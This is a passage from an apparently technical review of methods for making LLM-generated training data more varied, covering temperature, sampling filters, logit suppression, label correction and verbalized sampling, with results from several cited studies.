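Schaeffer and colleagues also dispute that the answers form two groups. The two-dimensional plot showed only 25 to 41 per cent of the variation in their own answers, and none of three clustering methods found exactly two clusters in them. When they read the texts, they found one dominant metaphor, the river, which appeared in 80.5 per cent of the 750 new answers about time and 90.2 per cent of the original ones. The weaver appeared in 13.6 per cent of the new answers and about 3 per cent of the original ones. A sculptor and a pickpocket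 were both more common than the weaver in the new answers, at 18.4 and 16.4 per cent. Many rarer comparisons also appeared, such as a glacier, a candle and a calligrapher, often from models that offered several metaphors in one answer. Among answers that used a single metaphor, the effective number of comparisons was 1.86. Two of the 750 answers drawn at random will both mention a river about 65 per cent of the time.

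Time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so the results for it overstate the general problem. Rare metaphors did appear in the ordinary output, which suggests that better prompts could produce them more often without retraining.

Neither study shows that people would give more varied answers. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and a crowd of human writers might do so nearly as often as the models. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to find out, but dropped the results because they suspected that most of the paid participants had used a language model to write their answers.

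Human baselines exist for other tasks, including the survey comparison of Skobelev and colleagues. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, 2024) provides one that is closer to the film reviews of a sentiment dataset. Wu and colleagues took 742 books with ten reviews each from Goodreads, a website where readers rate books, and asked several models to review the same titles. The readers' average sentiment per book ranged from almost 0 (entirely negative) to 1 (entirely positive). For the reviews by Llama 2's chat version, the average was above 0.85 for most books, including books that readers disliked. The models are now several generations old, and Wu and colleagues could only presume that the Goodreads reviews had been in the training data. They already suspected that post-training caused the difference.

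A developer can correct this skew by asking for equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. But that request does not specify how strongly the reviewer feels, what the complaint is about, or whether the praise comes with reservations, so the generator defaults to its most probable answer on those points.

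## Temperature and penalties on repeated words

A generator keeps returning its most probable answers partly because of the way the software draws each token. A developer can change the draw without retraining the model or rewriting the prompt, usually by setting the temperature. If the model gives token *i* the probability $p_i$, then at temperature *T* the software draws it with probability

$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{p_1^{1/T} + p_2^{1/T} + \dots + p_N^{1/T}}$$

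Here *N* is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities as they are. Values below 1 favour the likely tokens more, and near zero the software almost always picks the most likely one. Values above 1 flatten the distribution. This is the same operation as the sharpening by γ, with 1/*T* in place of γ, applied to one token at a time.

A temperature above 1 raises token probabilities to a power below 1, which shrinks the ratios between them. A token that is 100 times as likely as another at a temperature of 1 is only 10 times as likely at a temperature of 2. The least likely tokens therefore gain the most proportionally, whether or not they make sense.

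Suppose a language model is partway through writing a film review, and three tokens would continue it sensibly, with probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.02. Another 300 tokens would turn the review into nonsense, and they share the remaining 0.03 equally, at 0.0001 each.

| Temperature | First valid token | Second valid token | Third valid token | 300 invalid tokens together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
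| 0.7 | 97.9% | 1.6% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 90.0% | 5.0% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| 1.3 | 69.7% | 7.5% | 3.7% | 19.0% |
| 2 | 22.0% | 5.2% | 3.3% | 69.5% |

At a temperature of 1.3, the invalid tokens make up 19 per cent of the draws, and at 2 they make up about 70 per cent. Each invalid token accounts for only about 0.2 per cent of the draws at 2, but there are 300 of them. The second valid token, the kind of alternative the developer wanted, never reaches 8 per cent at any temperature, and at 2 it is back near 5 per cent.

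The damage also grows with the length of the text. In a review with ten positions like this one, the chance of avoiding nonsense at all ten is 74 per cent at a temperature of 1 and 12 per cent at 1.3.

### Filters and penalties

Among the valid tokens alone, temperature does what the developer hopes. At 2, their relative shares are 72, 17 and 11 per cent, compared with 93, 5 and 2 per cent at 1. So it would help to raise the temperature and then remove the invalid tokens before the draw. Three common filters attempt this by cutting off the bottom of the ranking:

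- *Top-k* keeps the *k* most probable tokens.
- *Top-p* keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*.
- *Min-p* keeps every token whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the top token's.

The software then rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. In the example at a temperature of 2, min-p with a fraction of 0.05 drops every token below 1.1 per cent, which removes all 300 invalid tokens and none of the valid ones. Top-p at 0.9 keeps 257 invalid tokens, because the three valid ones add up to only 30 per cent and it needs the rest to reach 90. Filters only remove tokens, so they never widen the set of possible outputs at a fixed temperature. Any gain in variety comes from making a higher temperature usable.

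A *frequency penalty* makes repeated words less likely. It lowers a token's logit (the raw score used to compute its probability) by a fixed amount for each time the token has already appeared in the output. With a penalty of 0.5, a token that has appeared four times loses 2 points, which cuts its odds to about 14 per cent of what they were. The count resets with each call, so the penalty does not reduce repetition across calls.

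Chung and colleagues extended the idea across calls with *logit suppression*. Their program counted how often each token had appeared in the dataset so far and lowered the logits of the 100 most frequent ones, the most that OpenAI's interface allowed. It lowered each logit by 7.5 for every percentage point of the token's share of the output, up to a maximum of 7.5.

In the example, if the first valid token makes up 0.2 per cent of all earlier output, it loses 1.5 points, and at a temperature of 1 the four shares become 67, 17, 7 and 10 per cent. The second valid token gets a larger share than temperature alone would give it at any setting, and the invalid share is lower than at 1.3. However, if the first token makes up 1 per cent of the output, it loses the full 7.5 points and almost disappears, and the invalid share rises to 30 per cent. Suppression can also make a frequent token unlikely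 when it is needed, such as "great" in positive reviews, where the word often carries the label.

### Chung and colleagues' test on eight tasks

Chung and colleagues tested whether more varied training text produces a better classifier. They generated the text with text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3. Besides classifying film reviews, the tasks were to detect clickbait headlines, to identify emotions in tweets, the roles of sentences in medical abstracts and the topics of requests to a chatbot, and to judge whether sentences were subjective or objective, formal or informal, and grammatical or ungrammatical. They generated 5,600 items for each task except the film reviews.

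They tried temperatures of 0.3, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.3, each with and without logit suppression. They started either with no examples or with a small pool of real ones, usually 18. They left top-p at 1, which turns that filter off, and set the frequency penalty to a negligible 0.02.

Both methods made the generated data more varied according to remote-clique, the mean distance between items. Both lowered label accuracy on average, and suppression lowered it more than temperature did. Suppression also moved the text further from the real data. The classifier trained on the generated data still improved with either method, but using both at once gave about the same accuracy as high temperature alone.

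A linear regression linked the classifier's accuracy to all three properties of its training data, with coefficients of 0.48 for label accuracy, 0.23 for diversity and 0.20 for similarity to real data. The three measures have different units, so their coefficients are only a rough guide to relative importance. The two methods have mixed effects because each raises one of these useful properties and lowers another.

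Suppression helped most with film reviews and clickbait, where the labels were already accurate. It barely helped with grammaticality, where only about half of the generated sentences matched their labels, which is no better than chance for two classes.

In two cases, temperature had the opposite of its usual effect. For medical abstracts, the generator often began sentences labeled "background" with "The purpose of this study was", which states an objective. Higher temperature and suppression both made this mistake less common, so label accuracy rose along with variety.

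For emotional tweets, the data was less varied at a temperature of 1.3 than at 0.7 when the program used neither suppression nor real examples. At 1.3, an average of 3,012 of the 5,600 tweets began with "I'm so", compared with about 840 at 0.7 and 0.9. At those lower temperatures, about 680 tweets began with "No matter what" and went on to give advice, which expresses none of the six emotions. At 1.3, about 32 did. Because later prompts contained earlier output, an opening that became common early may have grown even more common.

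### Correcting the labels

One way to address the drop in label accuracy is to keep the varied text and correct its labels, which Chung and colleagues call *label replacement*. They simulated this by using the models that had measured label accuracy, mostly classifiers trained on real data, to correct the labels.

With the original labels, high temperature and suppression together raised the trained classifier's accuracy by 9.4 percentage points over a temperature of 0.3 without suppression. With all labels corrected in both datasets, the gain was 17.8 points. Correcting the labels raised accuracy by 14.4 points for the varied data and, these figures imply, by only about 6 points for the less varied data. The table gives the gain in each case over uncorrected data generated at 0.3 without suppression.

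| | Labels as generated | All labels corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.3, no suppression | 0 | about +6 |
| Temperature 1.3, with suppression | +9.4 | about +24 |

So the gain from using both steps was larger than the sum of their separate gains. One plausible reason is that varied data contains more unusual items, which are informative if labelled correctly but harmful if not.

These gains are probably larger than a developer would get in practice. The simulated labeller had learned from thousands of real labelled examples, which the developer is trying to do without, and some of what it learned passed into the corrected labels.

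In a more realistic version, the labeller corrected only 90, 180 or 270 items, and a simple classifier for each label learned from those corrections and relabelled the rest. When the data was generated with high temperature and suppression, 180 corrections were enough for the trained model to beat GPT-3's own few-shot classification on average across the tasks. On tasks with many classes, however, the large gains came only when the labeller checked every item, and on film reviews relabelling by classifier could make the labels worse.

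Chung and colleagues also tried to remove items that fitted no label, such as a "review" consisting only of the title *Jurassic World Fallen Kingdom*. One of them read 360 items per task. About 21 per cent of the tweets fitted no label, compared with at most 4 per cent of the items in any other task. They trained filters for the four tasks with at least five such items, and the filters were at least 95 per cent accurate on held-out items.

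Removing the flagged items kept label accuracy the same or raised it slightly, but the trained classifiers did not consistently improve. Chung and colleagues suggest that the filters may have removed borderline items that help a classifier learn where one class ends and another begins. For a developer with limited time, correcting labels seems more useful than deleting odd items.

### Why filters can't separate good tokens from bad

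In the worked example, the valid tokens were all more probable than the invalid ones, so a good cutoff could separate them. Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested whether real models meet this condition, which they call *order calibration*. In one test, the open model Qwen3.5-35B wrote short stories beginning with "In". For each candidate second token, they forced the model to use that token, let it finish the story by always taking the most probable token, and had a language model score the result from 1 to 10 for grammar and sense.

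Good continuations appeared very far down the ranking. "Darth", ranked about 35,000th, led to a story about a small droid in Darth Vader's castle, which scored 10. "eeded", ranked 208th, led to the whole story "Ineeded to write a story, so I did", which scored 7. A cutoff low enough to keep the droid story would also let in many failures.

They repeated the test over three tokens in a row and found that the trade-off got worse at each step. Larger models did slightly better on average, but at every model size, a cutoff strict enough that 80 per cent of the kept tokens were valid still excluded most of the valid continuations.

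The amount of mixing depends on how strict the judge is. Banayeeanzade and colleagues set the threshold for a valid story at 9, so a story that opened "Inedible, the clock on the wall began to tick backwards" failed with an 8. Many developers would accept such a sentence in a dataset. The judge also disagreed with human labels on about a fifth of 100 sampled texts, and some of those errors would make a good ranking look mixed.

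To test whether the lost tokens mattered, they built an idealised filter that let through only tokens already labelled valid, and applied it to only the first two tokens of each text. For the ordinary filters, they tried many temperatures and cutoffs and kept the setting that gave the most variety while keeping at least 80 per cent of outputs valid.

| Filter | Mean embedding distance (higher is more varied) | Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) |
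|---|---|---|
| Idealised filter | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Top-k | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| Min-p | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Top-p | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| None | 0.25 | 0.86 |

Self-BLEU measures how many word sequences each output shares with the others. The distances vary by 0.11 to 0.15 around these averages, so the small differences between the ordinary filters mean little. The idealised filter is not available in practice, but its lead suggests that the model could have written more varied valid texts than the ordinary filters allowed.

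### How small losses compound

Raising the temperature would add only limited variety even if the model ranked tokens perfectly, because next-token probabilities fall steeply before the long tail begins. Banayeeanzade and colleagues call a model *shape calibrated* if each token's probability is proportional to the number of valid texts that continue from it, and they find that models are far from this. When they asked Olmo 3 for random digits, a few sequences were far more probable than the rest, although all were valid and should have been equally likely. Raising the temperature moved some probability to the rare sequences, but moved more to output that wasn't digits.

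They prove a limit for a simplified case, with four assumptions:

1. All valid texts have the same length.
2. The number of valid next tokens depends only on the position in the text, whatever came before.
3. The valid tokens always rank above the invalid ones.
4. Going down the ranking, each token's probability is a fixed fraction of the one before.

They measure diversity as the effective number of valid texts, the exponential of the entropy, divided by the number that exist. It equals 1 when every valid text is equally likely. Suppose the developer sets the temperature so that at least a share 1 − ε of the output is valid, and the text has *m* positions with more than one valid choice. The theorem then gives

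$$\text{Diversity} \le e^{-m\,c(\epsilon)}$$

where $c(\epsilon)$ is positive and approaches ln 2 as ε approaches zero. In words, diversity shrinks at least exponentially with the number of real choices in the text, and faster the more reliable the output has to be.

For example, if each position has two valid tokens, the fourth assumption gives the invalid tokens a combined probability of $r^2$, where *r* is the ratio between the probabilities of neighbouring tokens. For at least 95 per cent of texts to be valid, $r^2$ can't exceed 0.05 at any position, so *r* is at most about 0.22. The second valid token is then at most 0.22 times as likely as the first, so the most even split between them is 82 to 18 per cent, or 1.6 effective choices out of 2. Over ten such positions, at most about 11 per cent of the possible diversity remains. If 99 per cent of texts must be valid, at most about 2 per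 cent remains.

Real models don't satisfy these assumptions exactly, and Banayeeanzade and colleagues present the theorem as an explanation of the mechanism. In their tests with random digits, the trade-off became harsher as the sequences grew from two digits to four, which is consistent with the theorem. Longer sequences would have taken too much computation to check exhaustively.

A companion theorem covers filters. Suppose a text has 20 positions at which any cutoff that lets in no more than 5 per cent invalid tokens must also exclude a tenth of the valid continuations. A filter whose texts are valid 95 per cent of the time has to be that strict at each of these positions, so it can reach at most 0.9²⁰, or 12 per cent, of the valid texts. The theorem doesn't need the four assumptions, but it does assume that many positions are this difficult. Naming a US state is not, and a rule given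 only the number of valid tokens, not which ones they were, recovered full diversity with full validity on that task.

Matching the overall randomness of real text doesn't avoid the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026), a temperature of about 1.9 gave an OLMo model's continuations the same entropy as the training data. But fewer of the continuations resembled real ones, and a separate language model gave them lower probabilities than it gave the real text.

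### The dispute over min-p

The researchers who proposed min-p in 2025 reported, based partly on human ratings, that it made text more varied at a given quality. Jiang and colleagues then used it in their study of similar answers across models, and found that 81 per cent of pairs of answers to the same request still had a similarity above 0.7, and 61 per cent above 0.8. They concluded that a lasting solution would have to come from training.

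Schaeffer and colleagues reject that inference, since a sampler that never increased diversity can't show that changes made during generation are useless. They reanalysed the human ratings that the min-p researchers had released and found that min-p had no advantage in quality, diversity or the balance between them. The original analysis had left out a third of the scores, and its statistical tests were flawed. It had also misdescribed the raters' comments, which favoured an ordinary sampler more often than min-p. The min-p researchers added a second study with a new task and took it as confirmation, but Schaeffer and colleagues found no advantage there either.

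Most of the reanalysis first appeared in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025), which has the same lead author, so the two works are not independent criticisms. In a separate comparison by Banayeeanzade and colleagues, min-p output was slightly more varied than output with no filter and slightly less varied than top-k output, but the differences were well within the spread between runs. A developer has little reason to expect min-p to make a dataset more varied. It may still help keep text readable at a high temperature, as in the worked example, but top-k did at least as well.

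### Comparisons with human answers

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, asked GPT-4 to answer questions about life in America or political issues as a member of a particular group, such as Black women or white men. They collected 100 answers to each question and compared them with answers from people in those groups. At the default temperature of 1, GPT-4's answers were less varied than people's.

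They then raised the temperature to 1.2 and 1.4 and stopped there because GPT-4's text had broken down into strings such as "fon resir' potions". At 1.4, the text exceeded the human level on one measure, the share of distinct words and word pairs, but only because nonsense words counted as distinct. It stayed below the human level on the other three: the mean distance between answers, the spread of their embeddings, and the number of different positions the answers took on a five-point scale. The experiment used the mid-2023 version of GPT-4, so later models may break down at a different temperature.

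Wu and colleagues found the same limit when they generated book reviews. At a temperature of 1.2, reviews by Llama 2's chat version had an average sentiment above 0.95 for 82 per cent of books, compared with 3 per cent for reviews by Goodreads readers. At 1.5 with no top-p filter, only about half of the model's reviews passed a fluency check, which rejected text that a language model rates as too improbable. A top-p of 0.9 raised the pass rate to 99 per cent, but none of the settings they tried came close to the readers' range of opinion. They also tried making only the opening very random, by starting at a temperature of 10 and lowering it to 1.2 over the first 50 tokens, but this didn't produce more varied reviews either.

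In structured data, such as a table of fictional customers, the same few values can remain the most common at every ordinary temperature. Evstafev (2025), in *The Paradox of Stochasticity*, asked three small open models to invent people, each with a first name, last name and date of birth, at temperatures from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Of the 889 people they produced, 68 per cent had the first name John or Jane and 70 per cent had the last name Doe or Smith, and these names dominated at every temperature.

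Evstafev also reports that rare names clustered at temperatures between 0.3 and 0.7. This pattern may be chance, because there were only 35 different first names, and 26 of them each made up less than 1 per cent of the total. The test never went above a temperature of 1, so it shows how strongly the models prefer these names, but not how they would behave with a flatter distribution.

Survey answers change just as little within that range. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) generated answers from GPT, Gemini and Grok models at temperatures of 0.2, 0.5 and 1. The average answer on a scale from 1 to 4 moved by at most about 0.02, and the spread of answers changed only modestly.

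### What temperature does for the trained model

Temperature has had a small effect on trained models in several later experiments. *Domain-Specific Data Synthesis for LLMs via Minimal Sufficient Representation Learning* (2026) generated programming data at temperatures from 0.2 to 1 and trained a 7-billion-parameter code model on it. The share of problems the model solved on the first attempt stayed between 15 and 17 per cent with no clear trend. The share it solved at least once in ten attempts rose from 25 per cent at 0.2 to 29 per cent at 0.6 and then levelled off. The method steers the generator with a learned representation of the subject, which may have limited temperature's effect on the data. In *Private Seeds, Public LLMs* (2026), temperature had a moderate effect on diversity but little on the trained model's accuracy at predicting the next word, which depended much more on the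 number of generated examples.

Chytas and Singh (2026), in *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications*, compared temperature sampling with their own method, which slightly alters the generator's internal representation of a real example. They took 100 examples each from BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, and AG, a set of news articles, and asked Llama 3.1 to write more like them. They then trained two small language models on the results. The table gives test accuracy for one of these models, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters.

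| Training data | BoolQ | AG |
|---|---|---|
| The 100 real examples alone | 62.5% | 30.7% |
| Data from temperature sampling | 64.2% | 82.9% |
| Data from altered representations | 69.3% | 85.6% |

Even plain sampling therefore helped a lot on the news articles but very little on the yes/no questions. In a separate test, Llama 3.1 wrote claims about well-known people, and a language model judged whether they were true. The share judged true was about 20 percentage points higher with altered representations than with temperature sampling. Altering representations requires access to the generator's internals, so a developer who rents a model through an ordinary interface can't do it.

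### Models that no longer accept a temperature

Many of the strongest current models do not let developers set the temperature. According to Nette's *Options and Reasoning Effort*, a guide to a programming library, the newest Claude models and OpenAI's models from GPT-5.1 onwards return an error if a request sets the temperature. Gemini silently ignores the setting, as does DeepSeek when it reasons before answering.

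Users have run into the same restrictions. On OpenAI's developer forum, the thread *GPT-5 models* quotes an error message saying that only the default value of 1 is supported. In another thread, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a user found that the setting worked on the chat version of GPT-5 but not on GPT-5 or its smaller versions. NeuralN3t (2026), a user of the code editor Cursor, got an error from Claude Opus 4.8 stating that temperature "is deprecated for this model". OpenAI has allowed developers to set the temperature on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 only when they turn reasoning off.

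A setting that is silently ignored does more harm than one that returns an error, because the developer may believe the dataset is more varied than it is. The developer can check by sending the same request fifty times at each of the lowest and highest permitted temperatures and comparing the answers. If a request for a random city returns the same few cities at both temperatures, the setting has little or no practical effect.

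Where the temperature setting works, as on open models that developers run themselves, its useful range is narrow. Raising a low temperature to 1 removes the sharpening that the developer had added to the model's probabilities, and does little harm. Between 1 and about 1.3, developers can expect more varied wording but also some wrong labels, so they may spend the time they save on prompts checking the output.

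OpenAI's temperature scale runs up to 2, but pretests for *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) produced degenerate text at very high values. The temperature at which this happens depends on the model and the length of the text. In *Effect of Temperature*, NYU's guide for its researchers, Gemini 2.5 Flash completes a sentence about the sky at a temperature of 2 with "a really peculiar shade of chartreuse today", which is odd but readable. Errors have less room to accumulate in a one-line completion than in a 100-token review, which has many more positions at which a bad draw can spoil the text. Temperature can also be raised alongside verbalized sampling, a prompt that asks for several answers with their probabilities.

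## Asking for variety in the prompt

A developer can also ask for variety in the prompt, and can do so with any model, including those that reject a temperature setting. Unlike temperature, the prompt changes the probabilities the generator computes, because it is part of the *context*, the text the generator computes them from. Five common techniques differ mainly in how many earlier items the context contains. The table shows how a developer might use each one to collect positive film reviews.

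| Technique | Example prompt | Earlier items in the context |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request for something different | "Write an unusual positive film review." | None |
| Request to avoid the obvious answer | "Think of the positive film review most people would write, then write a different one." | None |
| List in one call | "Write five different positive film reviews." | Those earlier in the list |
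| Conversation | "Write a positive film review", then "Write another" after each reply | All those in the conversation |
| List with stated probabilities (*verbalized sampling*) | "Write five positive film reviews and give the probability of each." | Those earlier in the list, with their probabilities |

### Why earlier items change the draw

For two separate calls with the same prompt *x*, the probabilities of the two items simply multiply:

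$$P(y_1, y_2) = \pi(y_1 \mid x)\,\pi(y_2 \mid x)$$

In a list or a conversation, the first item is part of the context for the second:

$$P(y_1, y_2) = \pi(y_1 \mid x)\,\pi(y_2 \mid x, y_1)$$

People rarely put the same joke in a list twice, so a model trained on human text gives a low probability to repeating a joke that is already in its context.

Suppose a generator has only four jokes about cars, with probabilities of 0.64, 0.27, 0.08 and 0.01. It never repeats a joke within a list, and it picks the second joke from the other three in proportion to their probabilities. The table gives each joke's share of the output.

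| Joke | Separate calls | Lists of two |
|---|---|---|
| First | 64.0% | 46.9% |
| Second | 27.0% | 38.8% |
| Third | 8.0% | 12.6% |
| Fourth | 1.0% | 1.6% |

The effective number of jokes rises from 2.4 to 2.9. The gain is small because the calls are still independent, and 94 per cent of the lists contain the favourite joke.

Zhang and colleagues give another reason why lists help, based on their account of typicality bias. Preference training favours the most typical joke when the prompt asks for one, but the most typical list when it asks for five, and a typical list contains five different jokes.

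Neither argument applies when a developer asks for one unusual review at a time. The word "unusual" changes which review is most likely, but the calls are still independent, so the new most likely review can recur as often as the old one did.

### Rewording a request for one item

Schaeffer and colleagues tested rewording as part of their reassessment of the claim that all models answer alike. They started from the request "Write a metaphor about time" and chose five alternatives before collecting any data:

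- ask for a "creative" metaphor
- ask for an original and memorable metaphor without clichés
- ask for inspiration from an unexpected domain, with a bonus for originality
- tell the model that it is a poet known for startling imagery
- ask the model to consider what most language models would write, then take a different approach

They tried every phrasing on 12 topics, including love, food and the Internet, with 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Each model answered each request 50 times at a temperature of 1. One of their main measures was *effective rank*, which counts the directions in which the answers vary. It applies the Vendi score's formula to the spread of the answers' embeddings around their average.

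| Measure | Plain request | Reworded request |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank within one model | 17.4 | 28.9 (poet) |
| Effective rank, all 15 models pooled | 43.7 | 120.2 (poet) |
| Commonest idea's share of classifiable answers | 0.48 | 0.34 to 0.35 |
| Share of answers with no classifiable idea | 0.20 | 0.39 to 0.45 |
| Effective number of ideas | 3.34 | 3.99 (poet), 3.97 (avoid the usual answer) |

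All five phrasings raised the average effective rank. The poet phrasing raised it most and produced the shortest answers, so longer answers can't explain the gains. But effective rank can rise without any new ideas, because it ignores how far the answers spread. Metaphors about time were among the most varied of the twelve topics by effective rank, but among the least varied by average distance. The answers cluster closely around the river metaphor, and their small differences point in many directions, which raises the effective rank.

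The last three rows are a better guide to content. For these, a language model read each answer and assigned it one core idea. The reworded prompts reduced the share of answers with the most common idea. The number of distinct ideas rose only slightly, and the smallest p-value for that change was 0.39, so chance could easily explain it. In an earlier benchmark that Schaeffer and colleagues cite, an instruction to be novel also had only a marginal effect on the number of distinct answers, as counted by a classifier.

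Meanwhile, the share of answers that the labelling model couldn't classify roughly doubled. Some of these may contain ideas too unusual for any category, in which case the count of ideas is too low. Others may be striking phrases with no clear meaning. Schaeffer and colleagues did not settle whether the reworded prompts preserved quality. This matters for training data because a review whose meaning is unclear is also hard to label as positive or negative.

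### Lists and conversations

Zhang and colleagues compared lists and conversations with direct prompting (one plain request per call) on jokes, stories and poems. They used 100 prompts for each kind of text and collected 30 items per prompt with each method. Each list had five items. They measured variety as the mean embedding distance on a scale from 0 to 100, and used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to grade quality. The table shows the variety scores for GPT-4.1, with quality in brackets.

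| Method | Jokes | Stories | Poems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 27.0 (84.3) | 19.0 (59.7) | 10.6 (68.6) |
| List of five | 58.0 (83.3) | 27.8 (54.9) | 10.6 (65.6) |
| Conversation | 56.6 (83.9) | 20.6 (58.7) | 11.8 (67.2) |
| Verbalized sampling | 60.2 (83.4) | 29.2 (54.5) | 15.2 (63.7) |
| Verbalized sampling in a conversation | 60.6 (83.1) | 30.8 (58.9) | 16.2 (69.6) |

Asking for a plain list of jokes more than doubled their variety with almost no loss of quality. For stories, it raised variety by nine points and lowered quality by five, and for poems it added no variety. Each joke has a single idea that the next joke can avoid, but these poems all continue the same opening lines, which may leave less room to differ.

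Asking for stories one at a time in a conversation kept their quality higher than asking for them in lists, but added less variety. The conversation also makes the model process more text, because every call has to include all the earlier stories. Generating thirty stories this way takes thirty calls, compared with six for lists of five.

A longer list should avoid more repeats, since more items are in the context. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, tested this with 18 open models and a set of open-ended questions that people had put to a chatbot. They collected 50 answers per question in three ways: one per call, two per call, or a list of all the answers the model could produce. Their measure, *diversity coverage*, adds up the quality scores of the distinct answers and divides by the highest possible total:

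$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{10 \times 50} \sum_{\text{distinct answers}} \text{quality}$$

Quality is scored from 1 to 10, so coverage reaches 100 per cent only if all 50 answers are distinct and score 10. The table gives the results for a model chosen at random for each question.

| Prompt | Distinct answers out of 50 | Average quality | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer per call | 13.7 | 4.9 | 9.9% |
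| Two answers per call | 18.3 | 4.5 | 13.2% |
| All possible answers | 27.8 | 3.7 | 18.1% |

The long list doubled the number of distinct answers, but they were worse on average, and quality kept falling towards the end of the list. On a second set of questions, the answers were also about two thirds shorter. Shorter answers might not matter for book titles, but they could put many short reviews of a kind that few people write into a training set of film reviews.

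Coverage also rewards quantity more than many developers would want. A version of OLMo 2 with only 1 billion parameters had the highest coverage of any single model, at 23.8 per cent, ahead of GPT-5.4 at 21.1 per cent. The OLMo model wrote 42.6 distinct answers with an average quality of 3.0, while GPT-5.4 wrote 27.0 with an average of 4.7.

### Verbalized sampling

Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, in which a developer asks the model for five responses, each with its probability, and tells it to sample at random from the full distribution. In a second version, the developer asks only for responses with a probability below 0.10. Lowering this limit makes the output more varied, so the developer can use it somewhat like a temperature setting.

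A typical list of jokes presents its items as equally likely. Zhang and colleagues argue that when a prompt asks for a distribution, with a probability for each item, a typical answer approximates how common each item was in the base model's training text. They checked this with the names of US states. Claude 4 Sonnet's stated probabilities, averaged over ten trials, were close to the frequencies of the names in RedPajama, a public collection of training text, with a KL divergence of 0.12. Direct requests for a state kept returning a few names, such as California and Texas.

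If the same held for film reviews, the method would improve realism as well as variety. But states are a much easier case, because there are only 50 and their names appear often in training text, while almost every film review is unique.

Some evidence suggests that verbalized sampling makes longer texts more realistic. Zhang and colleagues used several models to simulate people whom a persuader asks to donate to charity. With verbalized sampling, the simulated donations came closer to those of real participants. The simulated speakers also resisted and changed their minds more often, although their language remained more complex than that of real people.

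Zhang and colleagues also had people rate how much the two outputs in a pair differed, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). Each kind of text came from a different model.

| Text | Direct prompting | Plain list | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |

For jokes, nearly all of the improvement came from the list. For stories and poems, the list did little, but the probabilities seem to have helped. The raters agreed well on jokes and stories but only moderately on poems, and each task had just 90 pairs.

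### How much of the base model's variety comes back

Verbalized sampling recovers part of the variety that post-training removes. Zhang and colleagues measured this on Tulu 3, a family of open models built on Llama 3.1 70B, with a version released from each training stage. The base model's poems had a variety score of 45.4. With direct prompts, the score fell to 20.8 after the model was trained to imitate example answers and to 10.8 after preference training. With verbalized sampling, it stayed at about 30 throughout post-training. After preference training, verbalized sampling therefore kept about two thirds of the base model's variety, while direct prompts kept 24 per cent.

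Karouzos and colleagues traced the loss of variety through the Olmo 3 models and concluded that it "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", that is, by changes made only during generation. However, the only such change they tested was suppressing the model's hidden reasoning. They did not test lists, conversations or any other prompt meant to increase variety, so their experiment doesn't show that these fail.

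Both results can be true. Training sets the weights, but the weights define a different distribution for each prompt. In Tulu 3, the distribution for "write a poem" narrowed severely, while the distribution for a prompt asking for five poems with their probabilities narrowed much less. The third of the variety still missing with the second prompt fits a weaker version of the Olmo 3 conclusion, that prompts recover some of the lost variety but not all of it. Some of that third may be incoherent poems, which a developer wouldn't want back.

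### Mathematics questions as training data

The most direct evidence for verbalized sampling as a source of training data comes from mathematics. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each write 1,000 competition questions per method, and had Qwen3-32B write the solutions. They then trained Qwen models with 1.7, 4 and 7 billion parameters on each set. The table gives accuracy on three standard collections of mathematics problems, averaged over both generators and all three trained models.

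| Training data | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No synthetic data | 32.8% |
| Direct prompting | 30.6% |
| Conversation | 33.2% |
| Direct prompting with step-by-step reasoning | 33.7% |
| Plain list | 34.3% |
| Verbalized sampling | 36.1% |
| Verbalized sampling with step-by-step reasoning | 36.9% |
| Verbalized sampling in a conversation | 37.5% |

Models trained on the directly prompted questions did worse than models given no synthetic data. The 4-billion-parameter model lost the most, falling from 40.7 to 34.5 per cent with questions from GPT-4.1. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to mode collapse. A thousand near-identical questions may teach a model a few narrow habits and weaken skills it already had.

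The best variant beat the plain list by 3.2 points, but it also used a conversation, so the fairest test of the stated probabilities is to compare the plain list with ordinary verbalized sampling. Ordinary verbalized sampling scored 1.8 points higher, and it did better in all six combinations of generator and trained model. The gain averaged 2.7 points with questions from GPT-4.1 but only 0.8 with questions from Gemini.

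The questions were varied, but not all of them were sound. One published example describes a triangle *ABC* in which the line from *A* to the opposite side bisects the angle at *C*, which is impossible. The trained models improved anyway, so a few broken questions in 1,000 evidently did limited harm. In a sentiment or sarcasm dataset, the generator would have to supply the label as well as the text, and this experiment did not measure how often verbalized sampling gets labels wrong.

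### Whether the stated probabilities matter

Liu and colleagues left verbalized sampling out of their main experiments because it performed about the same as, or worse than, asking for all answers at once. They compared prompts with and without a request for probabilities, both in the user's message and in the *system prompt*, a standing instruction that precedes it. The table shows diversity coverage after 200 answers to each of a curated set of open-ended questions.

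| Prompt for all possible answers | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| User's message, no probabilities | 26.1% | 24.8% |
| User's message, with probabilities | 23.8% | 19.6% |
| System prompt, no probabilities | 24.6% | 16.9% |
| System prompt, with probabilities | 25.5% | 17.5% |

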